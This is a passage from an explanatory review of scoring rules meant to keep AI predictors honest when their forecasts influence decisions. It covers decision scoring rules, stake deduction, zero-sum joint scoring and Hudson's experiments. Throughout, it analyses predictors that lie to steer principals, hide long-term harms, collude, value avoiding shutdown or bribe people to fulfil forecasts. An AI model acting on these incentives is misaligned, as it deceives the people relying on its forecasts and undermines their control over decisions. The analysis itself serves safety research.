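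All of this assumes the predictor cares only about its score. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) notes that the repair is unavailable when the predictor has a stake in the decision. Suppose a predictor values action 2 as much as 0.3 points of score. In the two-action example, the lie raises the chance of action 2 from 1% to 99%, which is worth 0.294 points to this predictor, but loses it only 0.223 points.

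*Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) proposes a way to avoid the random choice. The principal has some evidence of their own about one of the actions. The predictors forecast what such evidence would show for each action, and the principal scores them against it instead of against the outcome. The principal can then always take the action that looks best. This only helps principals who already have such evidence and who know, or can learn, how it relates to the outcomes.

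### Scoring only the error

Boeken and colleagues' alternative does not require the principal to know any probabilities. They split the expected Brier penalty into the forecast's error and the event's unpredictability, and they want to penalize the predictor only for the error. But the principal doesn't know the event's true chance p and can only estimate it from outcomes.

Suppose n similar patients receive the same treatment under the same forecast f, and a share m of them die. The penalty for that treatment is

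(m − f)² − m(1 − m) / (n − 1)

The first term compares the forecast with the observed death rate. On average it exceeds the squared error, (p − f)², by p(1 − p)/n, because the observed rate varies by chance. The average of m(1 − m) is p(1 − p) × (n − 1)/n, so the second term averages exactly p(1 − p)/n and cancels the excess. If the patients received different treatments, the principal averages the penalties for each treatment, weighted by the number of patients who received it.

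For example, if the forecast is 90% and eight of ten patients die, the penalty is 0.01 − 0.018 = −0.008. A negative penalty is a small reward, given because the gap is smaller than chance alone would usually produce. A forecast of 50% would have had a penalty of 0.072.

With only one outcome for an action, the formula divides by zero, and the principal cannot tell a bad forecast from bad luck. Two outcomes are enough to make honesty the best strategy, however noisy the estimate. For example, if two patients each have a 50% chance of survival, an honest forecast is 50%. Half the time both patients have the same outcome, and the penalty is 0.25. The other half, one lives and one dies, and the penalty is −0.25, so the average penalty is zero. A forecast of 20% would have an average penalty of 0.09, the square of its 0.3 error.

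Boeken and colleagues proved that the same idea works for every strictly proper scoring rule, as long as an accurate forecast exists. The expected gap between forecast and reality is never negative, and it is zero only if the forecast is accurate for every action that has some chance of being taken. They also give an unbiased estimate for numerical outcomes, such as a cost or a temperature. The result holds even if the forecast influences the outcome in ways other than through the action. When several forecasts would each come true if announced, as in the bank-run example with 10%, 60% and 90%, each has an expected penalty of zero, so the predictor has no reason to favour the extremes or to avoid the 90% forecast.

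The guarantee doesn't cover actions that are never taken. If the two-action choice comes up repeatedly, an honest predictor has an expected penalty of zero. A predictor that falsely reports 20% for action 1 gets the principal to take action 2. Its report about action 2 was true, so its expected penalty is also zero. The predictor no longer gains from lying, but it loses nothing either. The principal may still end up with the worse action, which is a serious gap in a method meant to let people choose well without writing down their values.

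If every action has some chance of being chosen (full support), the honest forecast is the only one with an expected penalty of zero, and the principal still doesn't need to know the probabilities. Boeken and colleagues illustrate this with a principal whose usual way of responding to forecasts rewards a false report. When the principal instead chose by a coin toss a third of the time, both the error estimate and the weighted score made honesty the only best strategy. Without the coin toss, the error estimate still ensured an accurate forecast for the action taken, but the weighted score did not.

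However, the incentive is weak when tests are rare, because the error estimate weights each action by how often the principal takes it. If action 1 has a 1% chance, reporting 20% instead of 50% adds only 0.01 × 0.09 = 0.0009 to the average penalty. Inverse-probability weighting would make the average penalty the full 0.09. A hospital that gives the rarer treatment to 1% of its patients also has a 37% chance of getting exactly one such case in a hundred, and the formula needs at least two.

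### Repeated decisions and single ones

Both methods suit small decisions that come up often. Wang and Pfeiffer consider a system that targets advertisements using information from several companies. Inverse-probability weighting fits this case well because a computer makes the choice, so the probabilities are known exactly, and occasionally showing someone a worse advertisement does little harm. The error estimate is better when people make the decisions and nobody knows how likely each one was, as with doctors treating many similar patients. If the doctors occasionally chose at random between treatments that are almost equally good, the forecasts for the less popular treatments could be tested too.

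Neither method suits a single large decision, such as whether to go to war. The error can't be estimated from only one outcome. Inverse-probability weighting works for one decision in principle, because the probabilities cancel in the expected score of a single draw. But the government would have to be willing to start a war if the random draw selected it, and the predictor would have to believe the government was willing. If the government limits the draw to actions it can accept, a single predictor's forecasts about the excluded actions are not tested.

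A developer could instead train the predictor on thousands of small decisions made at random and then consult it about the large one. But the large decision would not be made at random, so the predictor's honesty would depend on a habit learned under incentives that no longer apply.

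## Paying the adviser according to how well things turn out

A government that would never start a war because of a random draw can instead pay its adviser more when things turn out better for the government. The adviser then has no reason to recommend a worse option just because its outcome is easier to predict. This works for a single decision and needs no randomness, but it makes the reward depend on how good the outcome is, which symmetric scoring rules were meant to avoid.

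Companies do something similar when they pay executives in shares. In *Decision Scoring Rules* (2020), Oesterheld and Conitzer worked out which other payment schemes have the same effect. In their model, a firm asks an expert to recommend an action and forecast its outcome. The firm follows the recommendation, observes the outcome and pays the expert by a formula called a decision scoring rule. The rule is proper if the expert can never do better than by recommending the best action for the firm and forecasting its outcome honestly.

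### Selling shares in the outcome

In the two-action example, let outcome 1, which the principal wants, have a utility of 1 and outcome 2 a utility of 0. Suppose the principal gives the adviser one share that pays $1 per unit of utility. If outcome 1 has a 50% chance under action 1, the share is worth $0.50 on average, and if it has a 25% chance under action 2, the share is worth $0.25. The adviser therefore recommends action 1. But its pay doesn't depend on its forecast, so it has no reason to forecast carefully.

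The principal can also learn the forecast by selling the share in small pieces at a rising price. The first piece is almost free, and the price climbs steadily to a rate of $1 per share as the adviser approaches a whole share. An adviser who expects a share to pay $0.50 stops buying at half a share, because the next piece would cost more than it is worth. The amount it buys reveals the utility it expects. If the adviser reports an expected utility of m and the outcome has utility y, this scheme pays

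s(m, y) = m·y − m²/2

| Recommended action | Reported expected utility | Average payment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | $0.125 |
| 1 | 0.70 | $0.105 |
| 2 | 0.25 | $0.031 |
| 2 | 0.50 | $0 |

Oesterheld and Conitzer proved that, apart from some edge cases, every proper decision scoring rule is a scheme of this kind. In the simplest version of their model, the payment is

s(m, y) = f(m)·(y − m) + F(m) + C

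Here f(m) is the number of shares that an adviser with expectation m ends up holding, F(m) is the area under f from 0 to m, and C is a constant. f(m) must never be negative or fall as m rises, and the prices must not depend on which action the adviser recommends. If f is always positive, the adviser maximises pay only by recommending the best action. If f also rises strictly with m, maximising pay also requires reporting m honestly. The half-share example has f(m) = m.

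The formula also shows why these rules cannot be symmetric. In the two-action example, swapping the outcomes changes y from 1 to 0 and lowers the payment by f(m). The payment stays the same only if f(m) is zero, in which case the adviser owns no shares and a proper rule pays it a constant amount whatever it recommends.

### What shares cannot reveal

With two possible outcomes, the expected utility determines the whole forecast, because there is only one probability to know, but this isn't true with three or more. Suppose one reform is certain to have a middling result with utility 0.5, while another has an equal chance of the best result and the worst. Both have an expected utility of 0.5. Oesterheld and Conitzer proved that no proper rule can reward the adviser for honestly revealing which kind of reform it is recommending.

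To see why, suppose a rule paid more for an honest forecast of the certain result than for an honest forecast of the coin toss. A slight improvement in the odds would make the coin toss the better reform, but the adviser would still earn more by recommending the certain one. A proper rule must therefore pay the same for all honest forecasts with the same expected utility. So a false forecast with the right expected utility doesn't reduce the adviser's expected payment. The expected payment for any fixed forecast is an average over outcomes, so if the false forecast earned less than an honest one in some cases, it would earn more in others, and the rule would not be proper.

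The adviser can therefore recommend the coin toss, describe it as a sure thing and lose no money. This matters to a principal who wants to prepare for the bad result. Hudson makes a similar point against paying by utility, which is that the predicted probabilities can be valuable in themselves. An ordinary accuracy score is still safe for anything the recommendation cannot influence. A hospital could use the Brier score to reward an adviser for predicting the result of a blood test run before treatment, since the advice won't change that result.

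The number of shares can never be negative, which rules out short-selling. An adviser who had sold the firm's shares short would profit if their price fell, and so would gain by recommending the firm's worst option. Oesterheld and Conitzer showed that the same restrictions apply to each of several advisers, as long as the others' evidence doesn't limit what that adviser might know. So the principal cannot pay advisers according to how much they change the decision. An adviser whose evidence overturns the plan must earn the same on average as one whose evidence confirms it, if both end up with the same expectations. The principal can instead decide beforehand how many shares each adviser's information is worth.

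### Adding a small reward for accuracy

Boeken and colleagues, again assuming forecast-invariance, consider a predictor that gives a forecast for every action. The principal then takes the action with the highest expected utility. If the predictor's reward is the principal's utility, honest forecasts maximize its expected reward, but so do many false ones. In the two-action example, a predictor that reports 90% for action 1 and 10% for action 2 still leads the principal to action 1 and has the same expected reward, 0.5, as an honest one.

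Their remedy is to add a small accuracy score for the action taken. Let the accuracy score be 1 − (f − y)², where f is the forecast chance of outcome 1 and y is 1 if it occurs and 0 if not. With a weight of 0.2 on accuracy, the expected rewards are:

| Reports for actions 1 and 2 | Action taken | Utility | Accuracy | Utility + 0.2 × accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 25% (honest) | 1 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
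| 20%, 25% | 2 | 0.25 | 0.8125 | 0.4125 |
| 90%, 25% | 1 | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.618 |

As before, rewarding accuracy alone would favour the lie about action 1. The utility payment makes that lie unprofitable, and the accuracy score penalises exaggerating the merits of action 1.

Boeken and colleagues proved that this works whenever utilities and accuracy scores lie between 0 and 1 and the expected utilities of any two actions differ by more than the weight. Here they differ by 0.25. Steering the principal to a worse action then lowers the utility part of the predictor's reward by more than the weight, while better accuracy can add at most the weight. The predictor therefore leads the principal to the best action, and its accuracy score is then highest only if its forecast for that action is true. Its forecasts for the other actions can still be wrong.

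This result is compatible with Oesterheld and Conitzer's, although the predictor now has a strict incentive to reveal the whole distribution for the chosen action. Their proof depends on near-ties, which the known gap excludes. With only two outcomes, the gap isn't necessary. Multiplying out the reward in the example gives another share scheme, in which a predictor that forecasts f holds 0.8 + 0.4f shares.

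Suppose there are three outcomes, with utilities 1, 0.5 and 0. One action has a 52% chance of the best outcome and a 48% chance of the worst, while another is certain to lead to the middle one. If the predictor is paid the utility of the outcome plus 0.2 times a Brier score rescaled to run from 0 to 1, an honest predictor expects 0.52 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.67 from the gamble and 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.70 from the certain result. It therefore gains by making the gamble look worse than it is, even though the gamble has the higher expected utility.

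A principal who needs advice is unlikely to know the size of the gap. Boeken and colleagues suggest assuming a gap for high-risk, high-reward choices, such as a risky operation or a bold marketing campaign, where acting may be much better or much worse than doing nothing. The assumption is less plausible with many options. If ten actions have utilities between 0 and 1, at least two must be within 0.12 of each other. However, the proof only uses the gap between the best action and the rest.

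A wrong guess about the gap also does limited harm. The predictor never gives up more utility than it can gain from the accuracy score, so the principal's expected loss is at most the weight. In the three-outcome example, it is 0.02. A cautious principal can choose a tiny weight, but this weakens the incentive to be accurate. With a weight of 0.01, a forecast that is wrong by 20 percentage points lowers the predictor's reward by only 0.0004 on average, which could easily be too small to detect amid the noise when an AI learns from outcomes worth 0 or 1.

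### Advisers who already have a stake

Some advisers have a stake in the decision apart from any payment for their advice. Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, gives the example of a mayor who will hold a ceremony in the park, or rent a banquet hall if rain is too likely. The weather forecaster is related to the hall's owner and may get a small kickback if the mayor rents it.

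Suppose the mayor rents the hall if the forecast chance of rain is at least 50%. The forecaster believes the true chance is 40%, and the kickback is worth 0.1 points of Brier score. An honest forecast has an expected score of −0.48. A forecast of 50% has an expected score of −0.50, but the kickback raises the forecaster's total to −0.40, so the forecaster exaggerates.

Boutilier's solution is to subtract the kickback from the score. The mayor deducts 0.1 whenever the ceremony is in the hall, so the forecaster's total for exaggerating falls back to −0.50. Boutilier proved that every proper payment for such an expert is an ordinary proper score minus whatever the expert gains from the decision. The mayor must promise to make the right deduction afterwards, but doesn't have to reveal the threshold in advance. The expert may refuse to take part if the deduction is larger than the score, so the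 mayor may also have to raise the payment.

Boutilier's deduction cancels the adviser's own interests instead of giving the adviser the principal's, as shares do. The payment therefore doesn't depend on the mayor's values, but the mayor has to know the forecaster's. If the mayor underestimates the kickback by 0.02 points, the forecaster will shift the forecast by up to 10 percentage points to get the hall rented. Boutilier showed that the resulting loss is limited, because a small shift changes the decision only when the true chance is near the threshold, where the mayor barely prefers one venue to the other.

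Boutilier's model also avoids the problem of untested forecasts, because the mayor's choice doesn't affect the rain and the mayor sees whether it rains either way. It is also easier to pay for good recommendations in such situations. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) describes scoring a recommendation by what it would have been worth to the principal given what happened, whether or not the principal followed it. If the forecaster recommends the park and the day is dry, the recommendation scores well even if the mayor rented the hall.

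Deducting an AI's stake requires knowing what the AI wants, which is much harder than guessing the size of a kickback. The principal may even create the stake. *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (2026) finds that when a principal sets both the reward for accuracy and the rule for approving what a report proposes, the approval rule that serves the principal best removes the incentive for honesty.

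Shares can help here because they only have to outweigh the adviser's stake. Suppose the adviser in the two-action example has a stake in action 2 worth $0.30 to it. With one share, it expects $0.55 from action 2 and $0.50 from action 1, so it recommends the worse action. With two shares, it expects $0.80 from action 2 and $1.00 from action 1, so it recommends the better one. To choose enough shares, the principal needs only an upper limit on the stake and a lower limit on the gap between the actions' expected payoffs. But if an AI might place enormous value on some outcome, such as avoiding shutdown, nobody may be able to name an upper limit on its stake.

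### Rating only what happened

Hudson objects that paying by utility requires the principal to specify a utility function, which is often difficult. If this is right, paying this way brings back the original problem, and a principal who could specify the function could train an AI to maximise it directly. A co-author of the decision scoring rules paper disagreed in a forum exchange. On this view, the principal can read the forecasts, choose an action, wait, and then reward the adviser for the outcome that occurred, without having to value the outcomes that didn't.

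The reply is right that the principal has much less to write down. The city in the earlier example would have needed to answer about a million lottery questions to value every outcome in advance. To pay its adviser for one decision, it needs to answer only one question, about what odds would make a gamble between the best and worst outcomes as good as what happened. Rating outcomes afterwards can also catch things that nobody thought to list. A reward function that doesn't mention vases gives a robot no reason to avoid breaking one, but an owner who inspects the finished job will see the broken vase.

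Still, the adviser must make its recommendation before seeing the principal's rating, so it has to predict how the principal would rate each possible outcome. The utility function remains, as the adviser's estimate of those ratings. A human consultant already has much of the knowledge this requires, but an AI would have to learn it, probably from ratings of many past outcomes. Its estimate could be badly wrong for outcomes unlike any it has seen.

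The principal must also rate outcomes by the same standard they use to choose between options. Otherwise, even an adviser with a perfect stake in the ratings can gain by misleading them. Suppose a principal prefers the certain $2,400 to the gamble in Allais's first choice, but afterwards rates each outcome by the amount of money. The gamble pays $2,409 on average, so an adviser who earns a share of the money does better on average by hiding the gamble's 1% chance of nothing to get the principal to take it.

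Hudson also objects that an outcome can change the principal's values or their ability to report them. Suppose patients rate their own treatment. One drug cures most of them, and their average rating is 0.7. Another leaves them disabled but content, and their average rating is 0.9, although before treatment they would have rated that life 0.2. An adviser whose reward depends on the later ratings will recommend the second drug. The hospital could instead ask people who never took the drug to do the rating, but a decision that changes a whole society's values leaves no unaffected people to ask. The principal could then rate outcomes only by standards fixed beforehand, and those standards would have to cover outcomes that nobody has yet seen. This is close to what Hudson says the method requires.

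The payment rule has to specify what the adviser receives even if an outcome leaves nobody able to give a rating. Treating a missing rating as the worst possible one is a sensible default and requires only one value judgement in advance. But it doesn't help if the adviser's plan leads to someone forging a high rating.

Some harm appears only after the principal has paid the adviser. Suppose a city can repair a bridge with a cheap coating or a durable one. After a year, residents rate the cheap coating 0.9 and the durable one 0.8. After twenty years, they rate the cheap coating 0.3 because the steel under it has rusted, and they still rate the durable one 0.8. An adviser paid according to the first year's rating recommends the cheap coating. It also has a reason to leave the rust out of its forecast, because the city would choose the durable coating if it knew.

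The city could delay payment for twenty years, but an AI developer can't wait that long for each piece of training feedback. The city could instead pay after one year, based on another expert's estimate of the later damage, but then the adviser gains from any damage that expert misses. Accuracy scores have a similar delay, since nobody can check a twenty-year forecast sooner. But an adviser rewarded only for accuracy doesn't earn more just because the city is pleased with the bridge in its first year.

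## Two predictors scored against each other

An adviser rewarded only for accuracy earns nothing extra for selling the city a cheap coating, but it still earns more when the city picks the option that is easiest to predict. Hudson proposed a way to remove that gain without anyone rating outcomes. The principal asks two or more predictors about the same actions, takes one, and rewards each predictor for being more accurate than its rivals.

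With two predictors, A and B, the rewards are

A's reward = s(A's forecast) − s(B's forecast)

B's reward = s(B's forecast) − s(A's forecast)

Here s is any symmetric, strictly proper scoring rule, such as the logarithmic or Brier score, and both forecasts are for the action the principal took. With three or more predictors, each one's reward is its own score minus the average of the others' scores. The rewards always add up to zero, so this is a zero-sum joint scoring rule.

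In the two-action example, where the true chances are 50% and 25%, a predictor scored alone has a higher expected logarithmic score if the principal takes action 2, the worse action (−0.562 instead of −0.693). When two honest predictors are scored against each other, the switch to action 2 raises both scores by 0.131, so both rewards stay at zero. For the same reason, neither predictor gains if the outcome becomes harder to predict, as Hudson confirmed in a discussion under the post *Safe predictive agents with joint scoring rules*.

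### Acting on the more favourable forecast

Two predictors could still give the same false forecast. Suppose both report 20% for action 1, which is too low, and 25% for action 2, which is accurate. The principal takes action 2, and each predictor scores zero, the same as if both forecasts had been accurate. Now suppose a cautious principal believes the worse of two conflicting forecasts. If predictor A corrects its forecast for action 1, the principal still believes B's 20% and takes action 2. A gains nothing from the correction, so both predictors can keep reporting 20% indefinitely.

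Hudson has the principal do the opposite. For each action, the principal counts only the forecast they like best, and then takes the action whose best forecast is the most attractive. One honest predictor is then enough to get a good action tried. In the table, each predictor's reports for actions 1 and 2 appear in that order:

| A's reports | B's reports | Action taken | A's expected reward | B's expected reward |
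|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 25% | 50%, 25% | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 20%, 25% | 50%, 25% | 1 | −0.223 | 0.223 |
| 20%, 25% | 20%, 25% | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 50%, 60% | 50%, 25% | 2 | −0.253 | 0.253 |
| 50%, 60% | 50%, 60% | 2 | 0 | 0 |

If A alone reports 20% for action 1, the principal relies on B's 50% and still takes action 1. A's expected score is −0.916 and B's is −0.693, so A loses by 0.223. If both report 20%, either can gain 0.223 by switching to the true 50%. A also loses by exaggerating, since reporting 60% for action 2 leads the principal to take that action, and A's expected score is then 0.253 below B's. If both report 60%, either can gain 0.253 by switching to the true 25%, because the other's 60% still leads the principal to take action 2.

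### The proof

The general result concerns equilibria, meaning sets of reports where no predictor can raise its expected reward by changing only its own report. Hudson assumes that all the predictors know the true probabilities. The main theorem is that in every equilibrium, the principal takes the action they would most prefer if they knew the truth, and every predictor's forecast for that action is accurate. The proof has four steps:

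1. In equilibrium, every predictor expects a reward of zero. With two predictors, either can copy the other's reports and get exactly zero, so neither will settle for less. Since the rewards add up to zero, neither can get more.
2. In equilibrium, no forecast makes any action look better than the best action really is. Suppose one did. The principal would take the action with the most flattering forecast, and that forecast would have to be false. Another predictor could then report the truth about this action. The principal would still take it because of the flattering forecast, and the honest predictor would expect more than zero, which step 1 rules out.
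3. In equilibrium, no forecast makes the best action look worse than it is. Suppose one did. Another predictor could report the truth about the best action. By step 2 nothing looks better than that, so the principal would take it, and the honest predictor would again expect more than zero.
4. The principal therefore takes the best action. Each predictor's reward is now a strictly proper score for that action minus a number it cannot influence, so only a true forecast is optimal.

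Honest reporting by every predictor is always an equilibrium, because a predictor that deviates competes against perfect forecasts and can at best tie. Othman and Sandholm's impossibility theorem still holds for a single predictor, but with two, the principal can find the best action by applying the max decision rule to just one predictor's forecasts.

The principal also learns more than they would by paying in shares. An adviser paid in shares could describe a coin toss between the best and worst results as a certain middling result without penalty. Under the zero-sum rule with the Brier score, a predictor that did this would score −2 however the coin fell, while an honest rival would score −0.5, so the predictor would lose 1.5 points by lying.

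### Subtracting exactly the rival's score

Hudson also proved that nothing but a zero-sum rule will do, if the rule has to be symmetric and has to work for every principal with complete and transitive preferences. To see what goes wrong otherwise, suppose the principal subtracts only a quarter of the rival's score. If both predictors report 20% for action 1, the principal takes action 2 and each predictor gets

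0.75 × (−0.562) = −0.422

A predictor that switched to the truth about action 1 would get

−0.693 + 0.25 × 0.916 = −0.464

so both go on lying. Subtracting more than the rival's whole score creates the reverse problem, since two honest predictors would then earn more from outcomes that are harder to predict.

Hudson's post adds to the uniqueness theorem the condition that, whichever action the principal takes, honesty about it must be each predictor's only best report. Without this condition, a designer could alter the scoring rule for combinations of reports that never occur in equilibrium. Hudson concludes that incentives for honesty are unlikely to arise by accident. For example, if a company buys forecasts from two suppliers and rewards each for its own accuracy, both still gain if the company picks the predictable option.

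### Averaging the forecasts

The predictors' incentives depend on what the principal would do if their forecasts conflicted. If one predictor gives a new treatment a 90% chance of success and the other gives it 10%, few hospitals would ignore the 10% forecast. Hudson acknowledges that a principal may be unwilling to discard half the information, and shows that averaging the forecasts for each action also works, with two restrictions.

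One restriction is that the principal's preferences must satisfy Independence, the axiom that many people violate in Allais's choices. The other is that there can be only two predictors. Suppose the outcome the principal wants has a 90% chance under action 1 and a 60% chance under action 2, and three predictors all report 5% and 60%. Even if one of them switches to the most extreme report in favor of action 1, 100% and 0%, the averages are 37% and 40%, so the principal still takes action 2. No predictor can gain by changing only its own report, and the principal never finds out that action 1 is better.

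One of the two predictors can break the deadlock by reporting 90% for action 1 and 30% for action 2, which brings the averages to 47.5% and 45%. To do this it has to understate its forecast for action 2, but that forecast won't be tested because the principal takes action 1.

With three predictors, two could break the deadlock by telling the truth together. The averages would be 62% and 60%, and the two would gain at the expense of the third. Hudson proved that averaging works for any number of predictors if such groups can form. A principal who would rather not rely on groups forming can leave each predictor out of the average with some small probability, or pick one predictor at random and believe it. In equilibrium every draw leads to the same best action, so this kind of randomness never requires the principal to choose a worse one.

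### Forecasts for actions nobody takes

The theorem guarantees a true forecast only for the action the principal takes. Forecasts for the other actions don't affect the rewards, so a predictor has no reason to lie in them and only a limited reason to be accurate.

The rival predictor limits how inaccurate a forecast can be. In the two-action example, suppose A gives action 2 a very low chance, such as 2%. B can report just over 50% for action 2, and the principal will take that action. B's exaggerated forecast has an expected logarithmic score of about −0.69, so B gains if A's expected score is worse. In equilibrium, A's report for action 2 can therefore be anywhere from about 8% to 50%. If the true chance under action 2 were 49%, the report would have to be between about 48% and 50%. Forecasts can thus be far off for poor alternatives but must be nearly accurate for close ones.

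The scoring rule also matters. Under the Brier score, A could report 0% for action 2 because the penalty for a false forecast of zero is finite. The logarithmic score makes that penalty infinite. Hudson notes that the best rule for limiting these errors depends on the principal's preferences and what they expect the true probabilities to be.

Hudson also found a decision rule that makes honesty about every action the only equilibrium. The principal takes an action the predictors disagree about, if there is one, and otherwise takes the best action. This rule is far too fragile to use, because if two predictors agree exactly about giving extra care but differ by a tenth of a percentage point about withholding it, the hospital has to withhold it. Under the optimistic rule, by contrast, forecast errors of up to two percentage points reduce the principal's chance of getting the outcome they want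 by at most four points.

A principal who is willing to choose partly at random can get honest forecasts for more actions. With one predictor, the random draw had to include every action, however bad, but with two it can be limited to actions the principal finds acceptable. Suppose the hospital has another treatment, under which 25% of patients die, and draws only among options with a forecast death rate below 30%. A predictor might falsely report 95% for this treatment to keep it out of the draw. The treatment stays in because the rival honestly reports 25%, and the liar loses whenever the hospital uses it. Withholding care, under which 90% die, is never drawn. Giving the other treatment to 1% of patients causes one extra death per two thousand patients, compared with fourteen when the hospital withholds care from 1%.

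Hudson's proof requires that making an action look better never removes it from the draw, that making it look worse never removes another action, and that the forecasts for excluded actions don't affect the remaining probabilities. The hospital's fixed cut-off meets these conditions if the options below it are equally likely to be drawn. The principal doesn't need to know the probabilities or divide by them. But the incentive is weak for actions the principal rarely takes, as it is with scoring only the error.

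One use Hudson gives for such forecasts is training other AI systems. A developer may want to reward a system for proposing good actions, but can carry out only one proposal in the physical world and must judge the rest by their predicted outcomes. If the predictor favours predictable actions, the system learns to propose those instead of good ones.

### Many actions, or none to list

A conditional prediction removes a forecast's influence only if it describes the action in enough detail. Hudson gives the example of a diner who asks about each nearby restaurant but not about each dish. If a predictor says the diner won't enjoy a restaurant, the diner might then order something cheap there and not enjoy it. Asking about every dish at every restaurant prevents this but makes the list of actions very long.

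The principal can search a long list by repeatedly halving it. Suppose a city has 1,024 possible plans. The city asks the predictors what will happen if it chooses from the first 512 and what will happen if it chooses from the rest, continuing to halve the list in either case. It keeps the half with the better forecast and repeats the question, and after ten comparisons one plan remains. We can show that the predictors stay honest by working backward from the last round, where only two plans are left and the main theorem applies. The predictors know that the city will pick the better plan in that round, so they can treat the round before it as a choice between the best plan in each pair. The theorem therefore applies to that round too, and by the same reasoning to every earlier round.

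A shortcut needs only one comparison. A predictor scored only for accuracy predicts which plan the city will choose, and the city compares that plan with the set of all the others. In equilibrium, the predicted plan is the best one.

The predictors do work that the city would otherwise have to do. To forecast what will happen if the city chooses from the first 512 plans, a predictor must identify the plan the city would like best. It needs a good model of the city's values to do this, but nobody has to write that model down or reward the predictor for how much the city likes the result.

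Sometimes the principal cannot list the possible actions. For example, a newspaper that forecasts a bank run cannot list everything its readers might do. For these cases, *Safe predictive agents with joint scoring rules* describes a version in which one designated predictor publishes a forecast and another sees it, then makes a forecast that stays hidden until the outcome is known. In the earlier example, a published forecast of 80% made the real chance of a run 72.5%. The hidden predictor would report 72.5% and win by 0.011 points of Brier score. The publisher does best by announcing 70%, the only forecast that is still accurate after readers react to it.

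If forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each be accurate once announced, the predictors tie at all three, so they no longer favour the extremes. But they have no reason to announce 10% instead of 90%, even if the depositors would much prefer it. Hudson regards this version as second-best, useful mainly because it is closer to how people ask for forecasts now.

### The experiments

Hudson tested the zero-sum rule in the earlier toy world of eight actions and eight outcomes, where eight variables described each decision's context. A randomly initialised neural network set the true probabilities, and the principal had a randomly generated utility function. The principal could choose any action but was more likely to choose those that looked better, judging each action only by its most favourable forecast. Training used gradient descent on the logarithmic score and again accounted for how each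 forecast affected the principal's choice.

Hudson implemented the competition in two ways, both with a single model. In one, the model competed against a frozen copy of itself that made identical forecasts. In the other, Hudson used dropout, which switches off random parts of a network, to get two slightly different forecasts from the same model. Training improved each forecast in turn while the other stayed fixed. To keep the comparison fair, the predictors trained without competition also used dropout.

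Without competition, the predictors learned to manipulate and the principal's utility stalled. Under both zero-sum versions, accuracy across all actions and the principal's utility kept rising. The differences from ordinary training were statistically significant, though the paper's text doesn't state how large they were.

In another experiment, Hudson started with a model that had already learned to manipulate and compared three ways to train it to stop. Two were the zero-sum versions, dropout and frozen-copy. The third, a baseline, used the ordinary score without accounting for the forecast's effect on the principal's choice, much like training on historical data. The dropout version reduced manipulation faster and further than the baseline and gave the principal higher utility. The frozen-copy version did about as well as the baseline.

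That last result follows from the arithmetic, because a model and its identical copy tie whatever the principal does. Training therefore doesn't reward changing the principal's choice, only being accurate about the chosen action. A developer who can ignore the forecast's influence during training gets the same result without competition. Zero-sum scoring would matter more where the developer can't do this, for example when a model searches for the forecast with the highest expected score or when a market selects the predictors with the best records. The experiments didn't test those cases.

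The reason dropout did better is less clear. Hudson's published explanation is that when two predictors' forecasts for an action differ slightly, the more accurate predictor gains if the principal takes that action, which allows training to progress again. Hudson had earlier suggested that the principal tried a wider range of actions. Neither explanation has been tested separately.

Hudson repeated the experiments with averaged forecasts, with the Brier score, with more than two predictors, with a principal who chose only among actions with above-median expected utility, and with models already trained on historical data. These changes affected the results little. All the experiments used the same small artificial environment, in which a random network generated the probabilities and the principal followed a fixed formula. Hudson treats the theorems as the main result because they concern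 predictors that pursue their score more deliberately than current models do.

### When the predictors know different things

The theorem's strongest assumption is that all the predictors share the same beliefs. Suppose B knows nothing and reports 50% for everything. B's logarithmic score is then always −0.693, which only shifts A's relative score by a constant, so A again gains from predictable actions. If the principal averages the forecasts, A can report 20% for action 1 and 25% for action 2. The averages are 35% and 37.5%, so the principal takes the worse action, and A gains 0.131.

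The optimistic rule is also vulnerable. Suppose B is honest but wrongly believes that action 2 has only a 5% chance of success. A can get the principal to take action 2 by reporting 51% for it. A's exaggerated forecast scores −0.703 on average and B's scores −0.787, so A gains 0.084 and the principal again ends up with the worse action. The threat of being exploited keeps deliberate lies small, but the same incentive leads A to exploit B's honest mistake.

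Private information also changes which forecast is best for an honest predictor to report. Suppose predictors A and B have seen different small trials of a drug, and the hospital will use the drug only if their average forecast is high enough. A's trial alone suggests that 60% of patients will survive. But the hospital scores A only if it uses the drug, which is more likely if B's trial went well. A may therefore do best to report 65%. *Safe predictive agents with joint scoring rules* describes a long search for a pair of rules that would handle private information, which left Hudson sceptical that one exists. Hudson conjectures that predictors that repeatedly see one another's forecasts and revise their own would converge on shared beliefs, but a predictor might gain by misleading its rivals in the early rounds. The experiments with dropout don't settle this, because random noise gives neither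 forecast a lasting advantage.

One way to get shared beliefs is to use two copies of the same model. This works if each copy treats the other's report as fixed. If a copy instead assumes the other will match its report, it expects a tie whatever it forecasts and has no incentive to be accurate. Hudson considers it an open problem to ensure that a model treats the other's report as fixed and keeps doing so. Another hope is that separate models of similar ability will have similar beliefs. A predictor would then struggle to guess where it has an advantage and would gain little from guessing correctly. Hudson expects this to fail for sufficiently powerful models and calls it a stop-gap.

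In the forum exchange mentioned earlier, a researcher who co-wrote the decision scoring rules paper suggested a different arrangement for two predictors. One recommends an action and earns a share of the resulting utility, while the other forecasts the action's outcome and is scored on accuracy. Each has a reason to be honest whatever the other believes, but the principal has to rate the outcome, which the zero-sum rule doesn't require.

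### Collusion and other influence

Under the zero-sum rule, two predictors cannot both raise their scores by colluding. If both agree to report 20% for action 1, each scores zero, the same as if both were honest, and each can gain 0.223 by breaking the agreement. But this incentive works only on predictors that care about nothing but their scores. If both also want the principal to take action 2, the agreement gets them that outcome without lowering their scores. Copies of one model are the most likely to share beliefs, and also to share such a goal.

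Competition can also give predictors an incentive to change the outcome if they can do more than predict. A reader of Hudson's post gave the example of an election that everyone expects Bob to win. A predictor could bribe Bob to drop out and forecast a victory for Alice. Hudson agreed that this would benefit the predictor, but replied that predictive models can by default only make predictions. An AI system that can also send messages or spend money would not fit that description.

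### What the principal must still prefer

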